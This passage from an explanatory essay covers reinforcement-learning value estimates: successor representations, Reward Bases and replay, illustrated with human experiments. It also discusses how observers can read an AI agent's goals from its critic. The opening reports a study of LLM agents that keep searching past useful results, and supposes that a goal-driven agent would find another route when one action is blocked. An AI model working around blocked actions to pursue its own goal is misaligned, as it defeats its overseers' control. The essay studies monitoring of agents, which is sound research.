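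Zhang and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the agents fail to turn their judgments into a decision to stop. This explanation has the best support for the smaller models. The judgments were accurate, and the open models' reasoning contained the same judgments at 87–96% of decision points, so the models did not make them only because the researchers asked. Neither the models' beliefs nor a lack of information explained the searching, and accuracy rose when the software acted on the judgments for them.

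This explanation still leaves the cause of the gap unidentified. An agent that judges the last result useless may expect the next search to be useful, and the evidence on beliefs comes from only three models' reports about themselves. The improvement also did not depend on the agents' own judgments, because a crude count of the words a result shared with the question worked about as well.

The explanations call for different remedies. An external rule is enough for an agent that fails to use its judgments, while an actor with an outdated tendency needs retraining. Blocking one action would not stop an agent pursuing a goal, because it would look for another way to reach the same outcome. When the researchers removed the search tools and told three of the models to answer, the models complied at 89–98% of decision points. This is only weak evidence against a strong goal of continuing to search,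 because the agents had no other way to search.

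## Value readouts that can be recomputed when rewards change

An ordinary critic stores only a total of future rewards. Researchers have designed value estimates that keep the parts of that total separate, so that an agent or an observer can recompute it as soon as the rewards change. These designs remove some kinds of staleness, but each still depends on something saved from earlier learning.

### Storing visits separately from rewards

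The successor representation, which dates from 1993, stores how often the agent expects to visit each state. M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to state s′ for an agent that starts in s and behaves as usual. It counts the starting state as one visit and gives later visits less weight. The value of s is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′)R(s′)

where R(s′) is the reward in state s′ and the sum runs over all the states. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, a review of such methods, explain that an agent can learn M with the same kind of temporal-difference update that trains a critic, using visits in place of rewards.

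Suppose a robot goes from a hall through a corridor to a kitchen, where it receives a reward of 10 and the episode ends. There are no other rewards, and γ is 0.9. The table gives the expected visits after training and the values for two sizes of kitchen reward.

| Starting from | Visits to hall | Visits to corridor | Visits to kitchen | Value if kitchen gives 10 | Value if kitchen gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
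| Hall | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 8.1 | 1.62 |
| Corridor | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 2 |

If the kitchen reward falls from 10 to 2, changing one number in R corrects all three values without the robot walking the route again. If the reward rises to 20, the hall's value immediately becomes 16.2. The method can therefore correct values that are too high or too low, as long as the new reward is known.

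Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) simulated a classic maze experiment in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*. They let an agent wander at random, then repeatedly placed it at a spot that now held a reward. When the agent was returned to the start, one with a successor representation immediately had values that pointed along the shortest path, while one with ordinary stored values had learned nothing about the way there, even though it could look one step ahead.

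### A locked door

Now suppose the kitchen reward is 10 again, but someone locks the kitchen door. An experimenter keeps placing the robot in the corridor until it learns that the episode now ends there. Its expected visits to the kitchen from the corridor fall from 0.9 to 0, and the corridor's value falls to 0 too. But the robot hasn't been back to the hall, so its stored expected visits from there stay at 0.81. The hall's value is still 8.1 when it should be 0, because the stored visits are out of date even though every reward in the calculation is correct.

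A newly opened door causes the opposite error. If the door had been locked throughout training, the robot would expect no visits to the kitchen from the hall. If the robot then discovered from the corridor that the door was open, the corridor's value would rise to 9, but the hall's value would stay at 0 when it should be 8.1.

Russek and colleagues' simulated agent failed in the same way when they blocked its usual path and let it learn about the barrier only from the adjacent square. When the agent was returned to its starting square, its values still led it to the barrier. No choice of learning rate or other parameter fixed this, because the agent could correct the expected visits stored for earlier states only by travelling from those states again.

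The stored expected visits also depend on what the agent used to do. In the earlier example, the agent always went left to X, so from the start state S it expected no visits to Y. If the reward for Y rises from 2 to 6, the formula still gives S a value of 0.81 × 4 = 3.24, although the agent could now get 4.86 by going right. Storing expected visits separately for each action fixes this at S, but not at earlier states from which the agent has always gone on to X. Carvalho and colleagues describe the recomputed values as a good first guess that the agent can improve as it changes its policy.

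An agent that has learned several policies can do better by working out what each would earn under the new rewards and taking the action with the highest value under any of them. If the new rewards are a weighted mixture of the rewards it trained on, it will do at least as well as with any one of the old policies. This still doesn't help when the environment itself changes, such as when a door that used to be open is locked.

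### Reward changes and route changes in people

An agent could pass a standard devaluation test with either a successor representation or model-based planning. Carvalho and colleagues point out that either could therefore explain the classic animal results. A test that changes the route to the reward can distinguish the two.

A 2017 experiment tested whether people update their preferences when rewards or the paths to them change. Its 58 participants learned two sequences of images, one ending in $10 and the other in $1. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences, after the experimenters had changed them. In some games, the experimenters had swapped the two rewards. In others, the rewards were the same, but the middle image of each sequence now led to the other sequence's ending. Both changes made the initially worse sequence the better one. The experimenters then asked participants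 which first image they preferred.

After a change of reward or a change of route, a model-free learner should keep its old preference and a model-based learner should reverse it. A learner that relies on a successor representation should reverse it only after a change of reward. People adjusted after both changes, but significantly more after a change of reward, and they took longer to answer after a change of route. This suggests that people combine a successor representation with planning. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* (2025) also reports that people learn a successor representation alongside lower-order predictions.

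People might instead plan in both cases but be slower to learn new connections than new rewards. To test this, experimenters can put a new reward in a place that people have learned to avoid. Only a reward has changed, so slow learning of connections shouldn't matter. But someone with a successor representation should still fail, because their stored predictions include almost no visits to that place.

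*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest version of the experiment, which tested 520 people in a virtual bar or a virtual apartment. The most relevant group is the 130 low-risk drinkers who searched the apartment for hidden cash. They learned the best of four paths, experienced a change that affected only the later stages, and then chose again from the beginning without feedback. They adapted well to new rewards, but after a change of route they were not significantly more likely to switch paths than in a control condition where the best path had stayed the same (odds ratio 1.30, p = 0.855).

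However, they adapted just as well when the new reward was in a place they had learned to avoid, which a standard successor representation does not predict. Musial and colleagues suggest that people had stored how often they would expect to visit each place if they wandered at random, perhaps because the game made them try every path at the start. Such a model fitted their choices somewhat better than a planner that learns connections slowly, but the data can't rule out the planner, and the researchers had not preregistered this explanation. People also answered faster after a change of route than after a change of reward (about 529 versus 576 milliseconds), the reverse of the 2017 result.

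In the virtual bar, both high-risk and low-risk drinkers seemed to rely more on model-free values. If AI agents' reliance on these values also varies by setting, a recomputed value could predict an agent's choices in one setting but mislead an observer in another.

### One value for each type of reward

A successor representation needs a number for every pair of states, which soon becomes impractical as the number of states grows. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes storing one value per state for each type of reward instead. In a simulated room of 36 squares with three kinds of object, this took 108 numbers, compared with 1,296 for the successor representation. Agents using the two methods did about equally well when a different object became valuable.

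The agent learns each value with the ordinary temporal-difference update, using only that type of reward. It then combines the values with weights m that reflect its present needs:

V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

For example, a bell announces soup, which arrives one step later and provides 4 units of food and 2 of water. With a γ of 0.9, the bell ends up with a food value of 3.6 and a water value of 1.8. For a hungry and thirsty animal, both weights are 1 and the bell is worth 5.4. The animal then fills up on dry biscuits, and its weight for food drops to 0.25. The next time the bell rings, it is worth 0.25 × 3.6 + 1.8 = 2.7, although the animal has neither heard the bell nor tasted soup since the meal. An ordinary critic would still value the bell at 5.4.

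Weights can also rise or change sign, so the method also corrects values that are too low. In the earlier salt example, the lever's stored value was −0.9 and would have stayed there until the rats tasted salt again. A Reward Bases agent stores the expected amount of salt, 0.9, and multiplies it by −1 when it has plenty of salt and by 1 when it is short, so the lever's value switches to 0.9 as soon as the agent is short of salt. Millidge and colleagues' simulations reproduce this reversal. They also reproduce the lower dopamine response to a lever for devalued food, which appeared before the rats had received that food again.

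The main limitation is that someone, or evolution, has to choose the types of reward in advance. If sugar pellets and grain pellets both count as food, a change in the food weight can't explain why Adams and Dickinson's rats worked less for the kind of pellet that had made them ill. The agent would need a separate value for each kind. A successor representation is more flexible because it can be combined with a new reward for any state it already includes.

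Reward Bases does no better when the route to a reward changes. If soup stops following the bell, the bell's food value stays at 3.6 until the agent experiences the bell without soup. Each stored value also reflects the agent's old behaviour.

One version of the model can also understate values in a new way. To match evidence that animals learn less about food when they are full, Millidge and colleagues let present needs affect learning as well as choice. This in effect multiplies the learning rate by the square of the weight, so an agent with a water weight of 0.1 learns about water only a hundredth as fast as one with a weight of 1. If the agent later becomes thirsty, raising the weight won't help much, because the agent has stored so little value for the places where it found water.

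The separate values are much like the estimates Byrnes suggested training for each of an AI system's drives, but an observer would also need to know how much weight the system currently gives each drive. Millidge and colleagues assume that the agent knows its own needs, and suggest that an animal could calculate each weight from the difference between its body's current and ideal states. The needs of an AI system that follows changing instructions may be harder to specify.

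### Refreshing values before reading them

An observer could also keep an ordinary critic and update it before reading its values. To do this, the agent can plan ahead from each state of interest, or it can use replay, applying the temporal-difference update to stored or imagined experiences without acting. Russek and colleagues explain that enough replay can produce the same values as full planning, but too little leaves the values much like those of an ordinary model-free learner.

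The order of replay affects how many updates are needed. In the earlier example, the reward for X had fallen from 4 to 1, but the critic had corrected only the value of A2, the state just before X. If each replayed step replaces the old value, replaying the step from A1 to A2 lowers A1 from 3.6 to 0.9, and then replaying the step from S to A1 lowers left from 3.24 to 0.81. In the opposite order, the first update leaves left at 3.24 because A1 still has its old value. A method called prioritised sweeping avoids such wasted updates by starting with the states that lead to a surprising result.

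People may do something similar when they rest. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018) scanned the brains of 24 people playing a game about stealing money. The players learned which two-stage route led to the most money, then revisited only the second stage and found that the amounts had changed. Stronger signs of replay during rest periods predicted a greater change in their later first-stage choices. Larger brain responses to surprise also predicted more replay. The researchers measured replay but didn't control it, so the result doesn't show that replay caused the change.

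Replay and planning can correct values that are too high or too low, and can account for the locked door if the agent's model includes it. Russek and colleagues use both methods to update the successor representation's stored visits. Either method can still leave values stale if the records or model it uses are wrong. Replaying records from before the change would restore the old values. Carvalho and colleagues note that a standard planning method is guaranteed to find the correct values only if the agent's model of both rewards and transitions is accurate. DreamerV2's model, which overestimated the changed reward, would not have met that condition. A model can also deteriorate over time. *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay* describes a simulated agent that adjusts its stored values by replay from a model it gradually forgets.

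An observer could enter the correct rewards by hand, but would first need to know what the agent currently finds rewarding, which is much of what the observer hoped to learn from the critic. Recomputing the values is more useful when the observer knows the rewards and wants to find out which plans now follow from them.

### An agent that acts on the old number

A stale value can predict an agent's choices better than a correct one, as with the robot that kept choosing coffee because its critic was frozen. If an observer refreshes a copy of the critic in the example with X, the value of going left falls to 0.81, but the original agent still goes left. At that moment, the refreshed value understates how much the agent will pursue X, though it may correctly indicate what the agent would do with more time to plan.

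The same applies to the robot in the hall. If it chooses by its successor representation, an observer can use the outdated value of 8.1 to predict correctly that it will set off for the locked kitchen. An observer who recomputed the visits would get the correct value of 0 but would not predict this move. With Reward Bases, the observer has to use the weights the agent is using, even if they don't match its real needs.

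If the agent has only an ordinary critic, an observer could build a separate successor representation by recording where the agent goes. The observer could then combine it with the new rewards to work out what the agent's usual behaviour would now earn, but this would not show whether the agent had taken the new rewards into account.

An observer should record both the stored value and the recomputed one. A large difference suggests that the stored value is stale, provided that the observer trusts the rewards and model used to recompute it. The observer should also recompute values on a copy of the agent. If the agent chooses actions by its stored values, updating them in the original could change the goal the observer is trying to measure.
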